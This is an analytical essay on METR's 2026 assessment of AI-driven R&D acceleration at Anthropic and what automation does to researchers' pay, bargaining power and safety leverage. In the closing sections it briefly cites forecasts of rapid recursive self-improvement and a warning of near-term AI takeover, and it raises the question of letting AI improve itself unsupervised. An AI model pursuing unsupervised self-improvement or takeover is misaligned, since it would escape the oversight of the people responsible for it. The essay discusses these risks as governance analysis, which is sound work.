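METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those estimates, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times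 the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR based its conclusions on Anthropic's data, most of which outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

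Companies don't always exaggerate the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated it. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data METR could see included headcounts and records attributing progress to particular members of staff. Such records could help settle how few people set the pace, at least at one company.

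Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing. A trial in which developers do some tasks without AI would be better evidence, but METR (2026) found that some developers avoid submitting tasks they would hate to do without it.

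The 12-fold gain and the doubling could both be roughly right, because the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest (Amdahl's law). If AI makes a fraction a of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − a + a/12) times as fast. It doubles in speed when a is about 55 percent. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the whole process would be only 2.2 times as fast as without AI. The other 45 percent would include waiting for experiments, checking results and deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

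### Two predictions about the best researchers

Epoch AI expects the best researchers to gain from automation. As research turns into managing "an army of Claudes", people with good intuition and long experience running projects should become more productive, and $100 million a year might not be enough to hire them. The researchers whose fears Axios reported instead expect to lose their bargaining power to automation.

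AI could first raise the value of the best researchers and then lower it. In Epoch AI's example, the best researcher gets one more insight from ten experiments than the other researcher does. If agents do the labour, the company has enough chips to run 100 experiments, and both researchers keep their success rates, the best one gets ten more insights. But if AI also learns to choose experiments, her value depends on how much better she is than the best alternative, which may then be a model.

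| Stage | Experiments | Her success rate | Best alternative | Her extra insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 10 | 30% | 20% (a person) | 1 |
| AI does the labour | 100 | 30% | 20% (a person) | 10 |
| AI is nearly as good at choosing | 100 | 30% | 28% (a model) | 2 |
| AI is as good at choosing | 100 | 30% | 30% (a model) | 0 |

The researcher's value peaks just before it collapses, even though her ability never changes. If the company lacks the chips to run more than ten experiments, she gains much less in the middle stage. Epoch AI's prediction therefore depends on compute growing along with the supply of agents.

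The change comes when a team that lets a model choose its experiments does as well as a team led by one of the best researchers, given the same compute. A company could run that comparison privately. From outside, the closest signs would be that the original authors accept agents' papers in a repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' test, or that a company loses a star researcher, makes no counter-offer and doesn't fall behind. We could not tell which stage we are in from record pay, which should be very high shortly before it falls, or from the share of code that AI writes. One OpenAI pretraining researcher believes he is still a better judge than AI of which ideas deserve attention, but he is not at all sure that this will last.

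### Bidding, know-how and borders

In the middle stage, companies should bid more for the people who direct agents, and especially for those who can automate research further. Lilian Weng rejoined OpenAI in the summer of 2026, reportedly to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. If she and her colleagues succeed, companies will have less reason to bid for researchers like them. Researchers who expect this should want their money soon, and companies that expect it should want to pay over several years and only if the researcher is still useful. Once companies stop paying a premium for researchers, they can spend the money on chips instead.

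Automation also changes where know-how is kept. A person may forget to write down why an experiment failed, but a company can save everything its agents do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's researchers now ask for less help on an internal support channel and that one team has ended its human-staffed support sessions. Researchers now ask a model what they used to ask an experienced colleague. Knowledge of failed experiments was the best reason to hire a rival's researcher, and it may end up in a log that a thief can copy.

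Anthropic seems to believe that some of its most valuable know-how can already be written down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration could give others a roadmap for going faster. He also had commercial reasons for secrecy, but publishing the knowledge would carry little risk if only people who had done the work could use it.

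When AI systems do the research, stolen weights become more useful because the stolen model can help build its successor. A thief would still need enough chips to run thousands of copies and the experiments they propose. Hiring a lab's researchers then spreads less of its research advantage. Garden leave and exit bans therefore protect less of that advantage, and security for weights and logs protects more.

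The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so rivals could not buy access to them. If a leader is three months ahead and only its pace doubles, it makes two years of progress at the old rate in the next year while its rival makes one, and its lead grows to 15 months. If both companies double their pace, the capability gap stays the same but the rival closes it in half the time, so the leader has six weeks to test a model before the rival catches up. OpenAI also reports heavy use of agents, so the second case may be closer to the truth.

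Student visas lose strategic value first, because students take the longest to become key researchers. If that takes seven years, as assumed earlier, a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 becomes a key researcher in 2033. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. A government that trusted this forecast would still want foreign students for many reasons, but not to win the race. Visas for people who are already key researchers could matter more for a few years, because each of them would direct far more work. After that, those visas might hardly matter, while controls on chips would matter throughout.

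### When the work can go on without the people who refuse

A researcher's threat to leave also carries more weight at first, then less once agents no longer need direction. Until then, if she leaves, nobody else fully understands the task her agents were working on. Her bargaining power probably rises less than her pay, because a colleague can read the logs and take over.

In the earlier example, losing twenty researchers would have cost the company $1.2 billion, three times as much as the delay they demanded, because other staff could do only 40 percent of their work. If the remaining staff and their AI agents can do 80 percent, the loss falls to $400 million, the same as the delay. The company then gains nothing by conceding, even if it is certain that all twenty will leave.

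Agents could have the same effect across the industry by making replacements better. On Coelho's assumptions, it takes five times as many resignations to halve progress if each replacement does 40 percent of the departed person's work rather than 25 percent. An ordinary engineer with good agents might make up that difference. But if agents help the best researchers more than they help the replacements, as Epoch AI expects in the middle stage, fewer resignations would be enough to halve progress.

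OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. In a separate question about their team's compute, it was 30 percent. The questions were hypothetical, and people probably did not imagine losing their team's best member.

Researchers who care about safety have also been able to refuse other work and do safety research instead, whereas agents work on whatever the company assigns them. In one week of July 2026, safety received about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs people more than chips. But as agents do more of the research, the amount of safety work will depend more on how executives divide the compute and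 less on what researchers want to do.

### Whether to use the influence now

Researchers can influence a company's decisions only while it needs them, and it will need them less as AI gets better at choosing and judging experiments. The riskiest decisions, such as how much to let AI improve itself unsupervised, may come at about the same time. This suggests that researchers who want a say in those decisions should use their influence soon, while they still have it, to win lasting concessions.

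A company can drop a promise once it no longer needs the people who demanded it, and Anthropic has already weakened its own commitment to pause. It is harder for a company to escape a law or an outside evaluator with a legal right of access. In 2026, staff pressed partly for such measures. Because their leverage is temporary, this makes more sense than asking for one more month of testing.

Nobody knows how long the period will last. After METR's report, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made rapid self-improvement in 2027 his baseline scenario, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, takes such dates seriously but also tells readers to be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Kwa's model points to 2032. METR saw no major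 bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and results on those may be weak evidence of when AI will choose research directions well.

The uncertainty matters because leverage may grow before it disappears. Suppose a group of researchers could get 10 units of safety by threatening to leave today, or 20 by waiting a year, when each member would direct more agents. If there is a 30 percent chance that AI will have replaced them by then, waiting yields 14 units on average, so they should wait. If the chance is 60 percent, waiting yields only 8. In this example, acting now is better only if the chance is above 50 percent, so the fact that their influence is temporary isn't enough reason to use it now.

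They may not face such a stark choice. A group that wins something this year can ask for more next year, unless the company has dismissed its organisers by then. Finding out who would join, agreeing on the conditions and drafting the demands all take time, and they require less sacrifice than resigning. A group that waits until AI visibly matches its members' judgement will probably have waited too long, since the company will see the same results first.
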